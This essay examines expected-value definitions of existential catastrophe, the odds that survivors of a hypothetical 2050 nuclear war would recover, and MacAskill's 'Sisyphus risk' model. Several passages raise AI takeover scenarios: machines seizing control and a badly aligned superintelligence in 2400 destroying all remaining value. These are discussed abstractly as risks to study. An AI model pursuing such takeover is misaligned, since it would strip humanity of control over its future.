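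According to *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper on how to improve the long-term future, an action can change expected value by changing either the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe or how good the future will be if humanity avoids one. The loss from the war splits in a similar way, into (1 − r) for the chance that nobody recovers and r(1 − k) for the lower value of a recovered future. In the second row, almost all of the loss comes from the lower value of a recovered future, which accounts for 57 percentage points, compared with 5 for the chance that nobody recovers.

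Of the three readers introduced at the start, Ada judges events by their outcome, so the test does not apply to her. Carla thinks recovery was practically certain, but her conclusion that the war barely changed humanity's prospects follows only if k is also high. Even with certain recovery, a k of 0.4 means a loss of 60%. Ben calls the war an existential catastrophe because it halved the chance of recovery. If k is 1, the loss is exactly 50%, which does not qualify at α = 50% because Greaves's formula requires a loss greater than α. If k is slightly lower, the loss exceeds 50% and the war is an existential catastrophe, as Ben says.

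The values of r and k also depend on what "recovery" means. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, complains that writers use the word for anything from regaining industry to regaining a space programme that could lead to settling other planets. Arepo thinks the important question is whether civilisation would reach the stars. A lower standard for recovery gives a higher r, because regaining steam engines is easier than regaining computers, and a lower k, because more could still go wrong afterwards. If nothing else changes, the product rk stays the same, so two people can use different standards and still agree about the loss. They will get it wrong only if they combine an r based on one standard with a k based on another, such as an r from a study of steam engines and a k from a discussion of space travel.

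The value of k can be greater than 1. Suppose a pessimist in 2049 thinks that the superintelligence then under development has a 10% chance of going well, and that a civilisation with centuries to learn from the war would have a 20% chance. Then k is 2, and with r at 0.95 the war almost doubles the expected value of the future. The billions of deaths reduce this total, but by very little if the future is long enough. The nuclear war could therefore qualify as a eucatastrophe under Greaves's definition, which requires an increase comparable to or greater than the existing expected value.

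This result is harder to accept than the similar one for outcome-based definitions, because expected value is supposed to reflect what people could know. A defender could answer that most moral views forbid killing billions of people to improve their descendants' odds, whatever we call the event. One could also doubt that anyone has enough evidence for such a high k. Both replies seem right, but neither changes the classification if the pessimist's probabilities are correct.

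### What the threshold leaves out

A loss of 14.5% is enormous, but it does not count as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. Arepo argues that no natural line separates recoverable from unrecoverable disasters once we think in probabilities. Even a setback as small as the 2008 financial crisis might slightly raise the chance of early extinction. On some assumptions, our chance of lasting success is already so low that we might be in an "unrecoverable" state. Arepo would rather compare expected losses directly.

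*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a looser definition with no numerical threshold. It treats an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take, and invites readers to substitute their own definition. The paper's definition works for a permanent loss of human control to machines, which would be drastic on almost any measure. It is harder to apply to the war, after which some realistic paths are as good as before and others are much worse. Weighing these paths against each other leads back to expected value, as it does with Ord's "potential".

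*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which a threshold leads to bad advice. Governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction by forming a strong world government, but doing so would make the whole future 5% less valuable. A permanent loss of 5% is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so someone who cares only about preventing those would form the government. Yet this lowers expected value from 99% to 95% of what it could be. The paper suggests paying attention to "grand challenges", where the decisions surrounding them change expected value by at least one part in a thousand. The war of 2050 would far exceed that threshold in every row of the table.

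These criticisms make the threshold less important for deciding what to prevent, but anyone who wants to count existential catastrophes, or estimate the probability of one, still needs a threshold.

### The superintelligence of 2400

In the bad-recovery case, the superintelligence of 2400 is an existential catastrophe at any threshold, because it destroys all the remaining expected value. It is the first such catastrophe if the war destroyed 14.5% of expected value, which is below both α = 50% and α = 90%. If the war destroyed 62%, the superintelligence is the second at α = 50%, because the war also counts, and the first at α = 90%.

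A definition has to measure the second loss against what remained just before it, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord do with the regime. When k is 0.4, the recovered civilisation's prospects in 2399 are worth 40% of what humanity could expect before the war. Against that pre-war figure, the machine's destruction would be a 40% loss and would not count as an existential catastrophe, even though the machine kills everyone. Greaves's formula avoids this because it compares each loss with the loss extinction would cause at the time.

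A good superintelligence is less certain to count as a eucatastrophe. Suppose that the value of the future depends only on whether the superintelligence is good, not on whether there was a war, and that a bad one leaves nothing of value. Suppose also that the chance of a good one was 80% before the war. If k is 0.9, the chance after recovery is 72%, and a good superintelligence raises expected value by about 39%. People in 2400 would be relieved, but they already expected things to go well. If k is 0.4, the chance is 32%, and a good superintelligence is a eucatastrophe because it more than triples expected value.

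More generally, on these assumptions, the gain is at least as large as the existing expected value only if the chance of a good superintelligence was 50% or less. Greaves makes the same point without numbers. If a good outcome is already almost certain, it is close to being the status quo, so it cannot be a eucatastrophe, although failing to reach it would still be a catastrophe.

Recovery itself might bring the larger gain. If the survivors had a 5% chance of recovering and k is 0.9, the war lowers expected value to 4.5% of its prewar level, and recovery raises it to 90% of the prewar level. But it is hard to identify one event as the eucatastrophe, because the survivors' descendants rebuild over three and a half centuries and their chance of success rises gradually.

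The same difficulty affects the no-recovery case. Suppose r was 0.95 and k was 0.9, so the war was not an existential catastrophe, but recovery never comes. Each generation loses old skills, and the remaining chance falls by a tenth. No single generation loses enough to count as an existential catastrophe, yet after 22 generations less than a tenth of the chance is left. Cotton-Barratt and Ord prefer to speak of events rather than non-events, and would not describe billions of years in which life fails to arise on a planet as one long catastrophe. In the survivors' case, this preference seems to hide the loss. Greaves also offers a version of her definition that compares expected value at any two dates, and under that version an existential catastrophe could have happened between 2050 and 2600.

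### Whose evidence, and when?

The probabilities in Greaves's main formula depend on the evaluator's evidence, so two careful people can correctly classify the war differently. Suppose an engineer in 2051 knows of a hidden store of seeds, tools and manuals, and her evidence gives a 90% chance of recovery. A farmer who has never heard of the store has evidence that gives a 30% chance. If k is 0.9, the expected loss is 19% on her evidence and 73% on his. At α = 50%, the war is therefore an existential catastrophe on his evidence but not on hers.

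Greaves accepts that the classification depends on the evaluator, and suggests we might use the evidence humanity as a whole has. This would help if people could pool what they know, but the scattered survivors can't. When *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* was discussed, the reply in its defence was to imagine an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed. This observer would know about the store of manuals but could not foresee every choice the survivors' descendants will make.

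Another reply uses chances that exist in the world and do not depend on anyone's evidence. In this sense, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if the laws of physics already determine how it will land. Greaves suggests that political events might have such chances too. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Secret Lock-in is not a problem for this reply, because the dictatorship's chance of lasting is high from the moment it is locked in, and the discovery does not change that chance.

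But the chance depends on how closely we describe the world. A sociologist might give scattered survivors a 60% chance of recovery, while a biologist who knows that a crop disease is spreading gives them 20%. If the laws of physics are deterministic, then at the most detailed level of description, whatever actually happens always had a chance of 1. Expected value would then never change, and nothing could count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities partly because choosing the right level of description seems unhelpfully complicated.

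The result also depends on when the formula is applied. By 2051 everyone knows that the war happened, so supposing that it happened changes none of their probabilities, and the formula gives a loss of zero. Greaves calls this the problem of old catastrophes. One reply is that the war still counts as an existential catastrophe if we use the probabilities people had before it. Greaves also notes that scientists face a similar puzzle about how evidence they already have can support a new theory. That puzzle must have some answer, so a similar answer should work here.

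But it is unclear how far before the war we should measure expected value. Suppose that a future without the war is worth 1 and humanity's prospects after it are worth 0.38. In 2045, when war seems 10% likely, the war would destroy about 59% of expected value. On the last evening before it starts, when war seems 90% likely, expected value has already fallen by more than half, and the war would destroy only about 14% of what remains. At α = 50%, the war counts as an existential catastrophe when measured from 2045 but not from the last evening, although nothing about the war has changed. Greaves suggests using the probabilities from before the event was determined to happen. By the same reasoning, the political crisis that made war likely might itself be the existential catastrophe.

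### When everything ends well

In the good-recovery case, the war can still be an existential catastrophe even though humanity goes on to flourish. In the discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper, a commenter suggested the eruption of the Toba supervolcano as a possible past case. Some researchers think the eruption nearly wiped out our species, though others dispute this. The commenter claimed that only about a thousand breeding pairs survived. Another reader doubted, given the world today, that the eruption had destroyed most of the expected value of the future. The reader accepted the reply that humanity may have had a high probability of extinction before and during the eruption, and that this was already a loss of expected value.

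Under this definition, a risk can itself count as a catastrophe. If an asteroid is knocked onto a path with a 60% chance of killing everyone, expected value falls by about 60%. At α = 50%, this is an existential catastrophe even if the asteroid then misses and nobody dies, though most people would call it a narrow escape.

Greaves replies that if people do overthrow the dictatorship that had only a 1% chance of falling, she would say that an existential catastrophe was followed by an existential eucatastrophe. The first term means that the takeover was worth almost any sacrifice to prevent, given what people knew, and the second means that things turned out far better than they expected. The same description fits the war if r or k was low. It is more informative than either term alone, but people in 2500 would still have to say that they live after an existential catastrophe.

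Her preferred definition complicates this reply because it requires a "permanent" loss of a large fraction of expected value. If "permanent" means that the loss must actually last, the recovery shows that the war was not an existential catastrophe, and the definition again depends on the outcome. If it means only that in 2051 the prospects look worse for every later period, the war can still count as one. The second reading fits better with her description of the dictatorship, but she gives that description with a definition that does not mention permanence.

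Vasco Grilo, in a 2024 commentary on Greaves, welcomes the condition because it excludes temporary losses, and applies it even to extinction. He argues that if an asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs killed all humans, another intelligent species would probably evolve. He assumes this would take 132 million years on average, which is the 66 million years since that earlier impact, doubled to allow for further impacts. He also assumes that the Earth will stay habitable for a billion years, which leaves a chance of about 0.05% that no such species appears. One past case is very weak evidence for such a small probability, and Grilo quotes Greaves and William MacAskill as calling the chance that humanity would re-evolve minuscule.

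If Grilo were right, Greaves's formula would also need a careful definition of X. The formula compares every loss with the loss from extinction, so if human extinction caused little loss, much smaller disasters would count as existential catastrophes. To avoid this, X would have to mean the end of all intelligent life that originates on Earth, including any species that might evolve after us.

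## Would survivors recover and build superintelligence, and would it go better or worse?

If an existential catastrophe is defined by expected value, whether the war of 2050 counts as one depends on the survivors' chance of recovery and on how good a recovered future would be. The EA Forum post *odds of recovering values after collapse* likewise separates the chance that survivors regain science, technology and a modern economy from the chance that good political systems and values then return. Researchers rely heavily on personal judgement to estimate both, because no worldwide civilisation has ever collapsed.

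### Would the survivors die out?

In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez published an analysis of whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to human extinction within about a generation. She compared three scenarios.

| | Half of all people die | 90% die | 99.99% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A limited pandemic | Nuclear war | War with nuclear and biological weapons |
| Initial survivors | 4 billion | 800 million | 800,000 |
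| Infrastructure | No major damage | Major damage | Extensive damage |
| Climate | No change | Nuclear winter | A more severe nuclear winter |
| People alive after the hardest years | Millions to hundreds of millions | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Probably tens of thousands |
| Extinction | "Exceedingly unlikely" | "Very unlikely" | "Fairly unlikely" |

The last two rows are her judgements. In the first scenario she doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere at all.

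The story's 8 million survivors fall between her second and third scenarios. They could also be the people left after the second, because she expects hunger and fighting to kill many of the 800 million who survive the war. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to between 80,000 and 8,000, even if infrastructure is intact and the climate has not cooled.

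That threshold is low because a population can regrow from very few people. Rodriguez puts the smallest viable population at 100 to 1,000 and cites research that traces today's 10 million Ashkenazi Jews to about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

She also gives a lot of weight to the distance between groups of survivors. If there are n groups, and each has the same chance f of dying out whatever happens to the others, the chance that they all die out is fⁿ. If f is 99% and the 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is only about 1 in 3,000. It rises to 45% with 80 groups of 100,000, and to 92% with eight groups of a million. Rodriguez finds a 99% failure rate implausible for groups that large, because a group of 100,000 would die out only if almost none of its members managed to farm, fish or find clean water.

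The calculation assumes that each group's survival is independent of the others'. But a nuclear winter would affect every region to some degree, and Rodriguez warns that the more closely the groups' fates are linked, the more her method understates the risk. If a crop disease had a 5% chance of starving every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

It is harder to say whether survivors could feed themselves. More than a hundred fit, well-supplied men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they did not know how to hunt as the local Inuit did. But Rodriguez estimates that between one and two billion people today are subsistence farmers. She also found that a popular survival handbook contains nearly all the techniques that would have saved several lost expeditions, or close substitutes for them.

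People who had never farmed would live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores while they learned. Rodriguez estimated in her written analysis that these stocks would last several months to a year if billions of people shared them. In a later interview, published as *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she estimated that grain would last only a week or two. With only 800,000 survivors, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last at least 50 years, which implies about five years for 8 million, although much of the food would spoil before then.

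The analysis is rough. Rodriguez says she spent from under an hour to ten hours on each part, and calls the sources for her supply estimates particularly poor. One reader broadly agreed with her conclusion but was more pessimistic about daily life after a collapse. The reader thought fear of disease might end cooperation beyond groups of about a hundred people, who could then only hunt and gather, and that starving people might already have wiped out the animals and plants that were best to eat.

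### Would they regain today's technology?

The philosopher William MacAskill has considered the same death toll as in the story, 99.9% of people, and puts the chance that humanity would eventually recover at well over 95%. This figure is also a judgement, though he has historical reasons for it.

The video channel A Happier World summarises those reasons from his book *What We Owe the Future*. If 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would be about as many as lived in 2500 BC, but they could take surviving machines apart to see how they work and look things up in books. Some would probably be engineers or chemists, and some would know how to farm.

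MacAskill also points to past disasters. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans but did little lasting harm to Europe's technology or economy. The atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people in Hiroshima and damaged or destroyed 90% of its buildings, yet a bank reopened within days and the city regained its population within a decade.

These cases are well documented, but they are weak evidence about the survivors of 2050. Hiroshima could get food, money and engineers from the rest of Japan, but nobody could send help to a ruined planet. According to A Happier World, no collapse in history has killed more than a fifth of the world's population. Recovery can be slow even when the rest of the world survives. Rome took about 1,400 years to regain its peak population.

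Haydn Belfield is more guarded in the book chapter *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk*. In a comment on A Happier World's script, he said he had concluded that extinction after a collapse and collapse without recovery are both unlikely, but that we can't rule them out. He gave no number there, so "unlikely" could mean a 3% chance of failure, which would fit MacAskill's estimate, or a 20% chance, which would not.

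One reason survivors might not recover is that people have already burned much of the kind of easily reached coal that Britain used to industrialise. A Happier World warns that without it, even 80 million survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise, so closing coal power plants now would also help any future survivors.

In a draft on recovery that she finished in 2020, Rodriguez was more hopeful. She noted that charcoal burns hotter than coal and can be made wherever trees grow, and that windmills and water wheels can drive generators. But by her own figures, survivors would still be far from modern energy use. A traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator produced a little over 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, while the average American's way of life takes about 90,000.

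A reader of the draft objected that expensive fuel might prevent recovery, not just delay it. If the economy never grew faster than the population, people would use any extra output to feed a larger population and would stay too poor to industrialise. Economists call this the Malthusian trap.

Small populations can forget how to do things, which is another reason for caution. Most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teacher, and a small community has few pupils who might become more skilled. The people of the Torres Islands in the Pacific lost the art of building seaworthy canoes. Europeans largely forgot how to make concrete after the fall of Rome, even though concrete buildings such as the Pantheon were still standing.

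The survivors of 2050 would have printed books, an advantage over both. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez counts some 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper lasts longest. Books cannot teach every skill, but she argues in Wiblin and Harris's interview that the most valuable knowledge is usually the most widespread. For example, millions of people know that germs cause disease, while few can do brain surgery. She thinks survivors would be certain to lose everyone in some critical jobs only if about 99.99% of people died, ten times the severity of the war in the story.

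Even if one recovery is likely, a long series of them might not be. Rodriguez thinks there are enough natural resources to rebuild civilisation once or perhaps a few times, but is much less sure about many times. If each recovery had a 95% chance of success, the chance of five in a row would be about 77%, even before accounting for the resources each civilisation uses up. Arepo has proposed a model that includes this depletion, in which the chance of industrialising again can fall with every collapse.

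### How long would recovery take?

Rodriguez's analysis of extinction leaves out the possibility that people survive but stay poor for so long that something else kills them. Her draft covers that possibility, and estimates how long recovery would take and the chance that it never happens.

She expects survivors to return to farming quickly, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently once the climate had settled after the last ice age. The industrial revolution, however, happened only once. Rome and Song-dynasty China may have come close, but nobody knows whether they would have industrialised. After Britain did, its methods spread so fast that no other society had the chance to do it independently.

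With only one case to go on, Rodriguez assumed that any farming society has a small, constant chance of an industrial revolution each year. The average wait after the start of farming would then be about 10,000 years if Britain's timing was typical, or about 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky.

She then guessed how much faster things would go for people who live among the remains of an earlier civilisation:

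- Natural resources and leftover goods: between half the original speed and one and a half times
- Surviving knowledge: 1.1 to 2 times as fast
- Faster population growth: 1.1 to 3 times as fast
- Surviving institutions, norms and values: 5 to 10 times as fast
- Hostility to technology: no effect, or a slowdown of up to a tenth

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery about 3 to 90 times faster. That gives a best guess of 100 to 3,700 years and a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years.

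The figures are more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. By far the largest factor is the one for institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, her best guess becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years. The ranges also apply the speed-ups only to the average wait, although under her assumptions the wait without them could easily be as short as 500 years or as long as 30,000.

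The draft estimates the chance of recovery by comparing how long recovery would take with the risk that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcano, kills everyone first. If recovery takes T years on average, the yearly chance of natural extinction is m, and both happen at random, then the chance that recovery comes first is 1 / (1 + mT).

The values of m rest on better data. In a 2019 study, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall worked out from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed that the yearly chance is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. From the longer record of the genus *Homo*, they concluded that it is probably below 1 in 870,000. The formula then gives these chances of recovery:

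| Average time to industrialise again | If m is 1 in 14,000 | If m is 1 in 870,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 years, as long as the first time | 4.5% | 74% |
| 10,000 years, with no speed-up | 58% | 99% |
| 10,000 years, sped up 3 to 90 times | 81% to 99% | 99.6% to 99.99% |
| 90,000 years, sped up 3 to 90 times | 32% to 93% | 97% to 99.9% |

Rodriguez's main conclusion, a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery, comes from the last two rows of the right-hand column. It implies at most a 3% chance of stagnation until extinction.

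That figure is probably too low. In the formula, only a natural disaster can prevent recovery, so it leaves out exhausted fuel, permanent loss of knowledge and further wars. When Rodriguez published the draft in 2022, she warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong and said she had come to think lasting stagnation somewhat more likely. Her main reason was that extreme global warming might make farming much harder, and temperatures would take hundreds of thousands of years to return to their current level.

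Other estimates of the time vary just as widely. In the 2021 interview, Rodriguez guessed a couple of thousand years at most. One reader of her draft thought about 200 years would be enough, even starting from hunting and gathering, because our ancestors spent most of the time inventing things that survivors could copy. Another expected much of twentieth-century technology to be back within ten years. A third called this incredibly optimistic, since earlier generations had already used up the cheapest resources.

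In the story, recovery takes 350 years, which looks fast judging by population growth alone. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Rodriguez says that a population could grow tenfold in about 100 years at the 1960s rate, the fastest in history, or in about 240 years at a rate she associates with farming societies. Growing from 8 million to 8 billion means three tenfold increases, which would take about 300 years at the first rate or 720 at the second. After the Black Death, Europe took two centuries to regain its numbers. Even if it had lost half its people, growth at that pace would take about 2,000 years to turn 8 million into 8 billion. The survivors' descendants might not need 8 billion people to regain modern technology, but nobody knows how few could run a computer-chip industry.

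Regaining today's technology does not quite guarantee superintelligence. Survivors of a disaster that technology caused might refuse to rebuild it. In her draft, Rodriguez doubts that such a refusal would last, because every community would have to maintain it for centuries, while any that broke it would gain an advantage. She gives no separate probability for superintelligence, but her argument is about technology in general and applies to AI too. If even one recovered state wants a superintelligence and can build it, restraint by the others may not prevent it.

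### Would they know how to make it safe?

MacAskill expects a society that rebuilds after a collapse to have lost almost everything earlier researchers learned about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend it to have. His article, posted as a draft for comment, is about a collapse that happens after people have built a safe superintelligence, so their descendants have to build a safe one again. In the story, the war comes before any superintelligence, so the survivors have only the partial knowledge of 2050 to lose, but they could lose it for the same reasons.

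Most work on alignment exists only in digital form, as papers, code and trained models. The solid-state drives in ordinary computers store data as electric charge, which leaks away, so they may start to lose data after a few years without power. Hard drives keep their data longer, but their moving parts decay. The company GitHub, however, has stored copies of code in the Arctic on film designed to last 500 to 1,000 years. Reading data from newer media, such as quartz glass, requires microscopes and software that a collapsed society would be unlikely to have.

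A surviving file may also be useless without the right machine. To run an AI model from 2050, people would need suitable working chips and compatible drivers, operating systems and software libraries. After decades in an abandoned data centre, the chips and the components around them would probably have failed. To make replacements, the survivors' descendants would first have to reinvent much of the computer industry.

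MacAskill's remaining reason is that much of what researchers know is not written down. They learn from experience which training methods work and how to interpret a model's odd behaviour. Many people can farm or repair an engine, but few work on alignment. If 2,000 people did so in 2050 and died at the same rate as everyone else, only two would survive. They might be on different continents, and both would be busy finding food.

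Matt Putz, a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, replied to MacAskill's article that people would try hard to recover this knowledge. Historians would be fascinated by a lost civilisation more advanced than their own. Investors and scientists would also have a financial motive, because anyone who learned which technologies had succeeded before could get rich by developing them first. By the time the new civilisation was close to building advanced AI, it might be able to read even badly damaged hard drives.

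Putz added that the rebuilders would discover early on that the previous civilisation had reached something like human-level AI. He thinks this knowledge would greatly change how they governed the technology and might make the problem easier the second time. This is most convincing in the scenario where AI systems try to seize control in 2050, because the rebuilders would know that machines had nearly wiped out their ancestors. After a nuclear war, they might conclude only that their ancestors had mishandled nuclear weapons. Putz also sees a danger in the old records, since people who knew in advance what AI could do might invest in it sooner and develop it faster than we have.

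Other readers thought MacAskill was too gloomy about storage. People can easily copy a file, so it can outlive any single device as long as somebody keeps copying it. One reader suggested that the main ideas behind modern AI would fit into a small book. But such a book could be dangerous. Another reader pointed out that the outcome depends on how much knowledge of alignment survives compared with knowledge of how to build powerful AI. A society that remembered how to build powerful AI but not how to align it might be worse off than one that had forgotten both.

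The survivors' descendants might also rediscover alignment methods. Some current ones, such as rewarding a model for good behaviour during training, are similar to the methods that make it capable, so people who worked out one might well work out the other. Nobody yet knows whether such methods would work on a superintelligence.

MacAskill suggests that a society that had barely survived one catastrophe might be more careful in a second attempt, but might also be poorer and worse governed. He thinks the second attempt would be more dangerous overall, because he believes today's society is on course to handle AI unusually well compared with how it could have gone. To illustrate, he supposes that the risk from AI is 5% the first time and 20% the second. If the value of the future depended only on avoiding that risk, a recovered future would be worth about 84% as much as ours. With a 95% chance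 of recovery, the expected loss from the war would then be about 20%, which is below both thresholds Greaves suggests. These inputs are guesses, and the loss would be much larger if the recovered society also had worse aims for its superintelligence.

### Would their values be worse?

Belfield thinks the more important question is which ethical and political systems would dominate a recovered world. Even a superintelligence that people control could serve a permanent tyranny.

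Nick Beckstead in 2015 and MacAskill in 2025 both argued that a global catastrophe would probably make values and institutions worse. Beckstead thought it could stall or reverse social progress and weaken open societies compared with authoritarian ones, especially if it struck particularly important regions. MacAskill expects the culture that follows to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open-minded. He also thinks the world is more democratic today than we should expect if history ran again, so a society that started afresh would probably be less democratic.

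In *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, a post written the previous September, OscarD (2026) replies that this is too confident. In the post's scenario, which is close to the one in the story, a country falling behind in the race to superintelligence starts a war out of fear, and a nuclear winter soon reduces the world's population to less than a billion.

Beckstead and MacAskill worry that such a war would destroy democracies in particular, since the United States and Europe would be major targets. OscarD accepts that they would suffer terribly, but argues that Russia, China, the Middle East and much of Africa would too. The regions that would suffer least are probably Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, which are unusually democratic. OscarD got this list partly by asking AI language models, but also cites a study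 that ranks Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the places most resilient to a sudden loss of sunlight. The argument seems sound for nuclear war, but it may not apply to a pandemic or an AI takeover, which might spare different countries.

OscarD agrees with MacAskill that a recovered world would probably be less democratic than today's, but still expects it to be democratic. If survivors live in many separate communities, the political system of the community that industrialises first and spreads across the world matters most. There is evidence that inclusive institutions help economies grow in the long run. *Democratic Resilience*, part of a continuing review of research on societal collapse, reports that historical societies in which more people took part in government tended to recover better from catastrophes such as large volcanic eruptions. However,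 all those societies recovered in a world that was still largely intact.

In the post, OscarD also tries to measure how easily democracy arises independently. OscarD had the AI model Claude list 74 major civilisations and score how democratic each one was and how much earlier democracies had influenced it, then quickly checked the borderline cases by hand. This gave about four independent origins: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois in North America and Tlaxcala in what is now Mexico.

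OscarD rates this as "weak evidence", which seems right. Even historians find it difficult to judge whether an ancient state was democratic, or whether it had borrowed the idea. Four in 74 is about 5%. If each new society had that chance of becoming democratic, the probability that at least one of 36 separate societies would do so is about 86%. But many of the 74 civilisations influenced one another, so they are not independent trials. And one democracy among 36 societies would not help much if another society conquered it or built a superintelligence first.

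OscarD expects the recovered world's values to be about as good as ours. Ruthless people might do best in the first months after the war, when they could take food from others. Over the following years, communities whose members trust each other might do better, because farming depends on cooperation. People would also inherit some moral knowledge, such as the belief that slavery is wrong. But one contributor to the wider debate suggested that if most countries emerged from a disaster with Soviet-style governments and working industries, they might join forces to hold back the few democracies. The same person was somewhat reassured that democracies and market economies first arose when the rest of the world had neither.

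OscarD suggests that if recovery takes decades or centuries, people in places like Australia may still remember democracy and want it back, but that this memory might fade over thousands of years.

David Denkenberger, who directs ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global disasters, replied that good values might return too late. A worldwide totalitarian state could make itself permanent before then. A temporary decline could also have permanent effects if people built a superintelligence during it and gave it the values of the time.

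## If the later superintelligence goes badly, which event should be charged?

In the bad-recovery case, a nuclear war nearly wipes out humanity in 2050, and in 2400 a superintelligence ruins everything the survivors' descendants have rebuilt. Anyone who breaks existential risk down by cause has to count that loss under nuclear war, AI, or both. MacAskill has calculated how much risk could arise in a similar way, but in his case the disaster happens after people have already built one superintelligence safely, and this difference in the order of events matters a great deal.

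### Sisyphus risk

MacAskill defines a catastrophic setback as a catastrophe that puts civilisation's technology back by at least 100 years. If a setback destroys a safe superintelligence, people eventually have to build another and face the same dangers again. He calls the extra existential risk from such setbacks "Sisyphus risk", after the king in Greek myth who had to push a boulder uphill again each time it rolled down.

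Let p be the chance of an existential catastrophe during the first transition to superintelligence, and let q be the chance of a setback if that transition succeeds. In MacAskill's simplest model, civilisation always recovers from the setback and the second transition is exactly as dangerous as the first. Humanity can then fail in two ways. It can fail at the first attempt, with probability p, or it can succeed (1 − p), suffer a setback (q) and fail at the second attempt (p). The total risk is

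p + (1 − p)qp

If p is small, this is roughly p(1 + q), so a 10% chance of a setback raises the risk by about a tenth of its original size.

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within a century. MacAskill rounds this to 17% and applies the formula to it. With q at 10%, the second term is 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or about 1.4%, and the total rises to about 18.4%.

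The proportional change is much larger for nuclear war, to which Ord assigns only 0.1%, than for engineered pandemics, to which he assigns about 3.3%. MacAskill supposes that there is a 5% chance of a nuclear war that causes a setback after the first superintelligence, and that the second transition carries a 10% existential risk. Multiplying these gives 0.5%, which raises the total for nuclear war to about 0.6%, six times Ord's figure. For engineered pandemics, a 10% chance of a setback would add one percentage point. These results depend directly on the suppositions. With a 1% chance of a nuclear setback, the total for nuclear war would be 0.2%.

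A second attempt could also end in a setback, and so could a third. Let E be the chance that humanity eventually suffers an existential catastrophe, however many attempts it makes. At the first attempt it fails with probability p. With probability (1 − p)q it succeeds but suffers a setback, which puts it back where it started, facing the same eventual risk E. So

E = p + (1 − p)qE

and solving for E gives

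E = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

If p and q are both 10%, E is about 11%, hardly more than the 10.9% from the formula with a single setback. If p stays at 10% but q is 50%, E is about 18%, compared with 14.5% for a single setback. As q approaches 100%, so does E, because humanity keeps repeating the dangerous transition until one attempt goes wrong.

Even so, making each transition safer usually reduces E more in this model than preventing setbacks does, because p applies at every attempt and q only adds attempts. When both are 10%, lowering p by one percentage point reduces E ten times as much as lowering q by one point. Lowering q reduces E more only when p(1 − p) is greater than 1 − q, which for a p of 10% means a q above 91%.

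MacAskill thinks that, at least for the first few decades, it is too optimistic to expect a safe superintelligence to prevent wars and pandemics and so leave q close to zero. Several rival states might control superintelligences, and the same technology that improves disease surveillance could make biological weapons cheaper. He also describes a slow setback without a disaster, in which a popular movement bans advanced AI after some frightening near misses, birth rates keep falling, and over the following centuries a shrinking population loses the ability to make computer chips.

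### How MacAskill wrote the article, and what readers objected

The article is labelled an experiment, which MacAskill explains in two comments below it. He was presenting the work at a Forethought meeting and published the draft so that anyone could make the comments he would normally get from colleagues in a private document. He also used AI wherever he could in the research and writing, and went from basic idea to draft in about a day. Most readers who replied on this point had noticed little or nothing odd in the prose.

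One reader found a more serious fault in how the article defines the first attempt. The article has it last until humanity reaches "robust existential security", including reasonably good global governance, but most of the argument concerns disasters soon after advanced AI arrives. A world with such governance would be much less exposed to setbacks. MacAskill agreed, and said the first attempt should end when people have solved alignment, even for superintelligence. He added that concepts often shift like this in AI-drafted text and that he had missed this case. The formulas are easy to check and do not depend on who drafted them, but q means something different under each definition.

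A commenter called Simon raised a deeper objection by comparing two coins. One is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Both have a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss, but if the second coin lands heads once, it is certain to do so again. If alignment is like the second coin, a society that has solved it once will solve it again, so having to solve it again after a setback adds no risk.

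In *All of Toby_Ord's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum posts, Ord calls this "a key point" and adds that many real risks lie between the two extremes. For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment always works and a 20% chance that every attempt has a 50% chance of failing. The risk at the first attempt is 10%. After one success, the 20% falls to about 11%, so the risk at the second attempt is about 5.6%. With a 10% chance of a setback, the Sisyphus risk would be 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.9.

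MacAskill accepted the objection and replied that the danger from engineered pandemics seems more like the fair coin, so it should be given more weight relative to alignment than his article suggested. The coin comparison also leaves out how much the second society knows about alignment.

Other readers doubted the size of q. One pointed out that robots do not catch diseases or need farms, so a pandemic could cause a setback only if it came before robots could run the economy. Another thought people would very likely preserve a working superintelligence, first on surviving hardware and later on longer-lasting storage. These objections concern a society that already has superintelligence, so they do not apply to the survivors of 2050.

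One commenter also objected to the 100-year threshold, because a setback of only ten years could force people to repeat much of the transition and might be more likely. Another agreed that the number of years is not what matters, and suggested that a simple model could define a setback as anything that takes a society from having aligned superintelligences to having none.

### Setbacks before and after the first superintelligence

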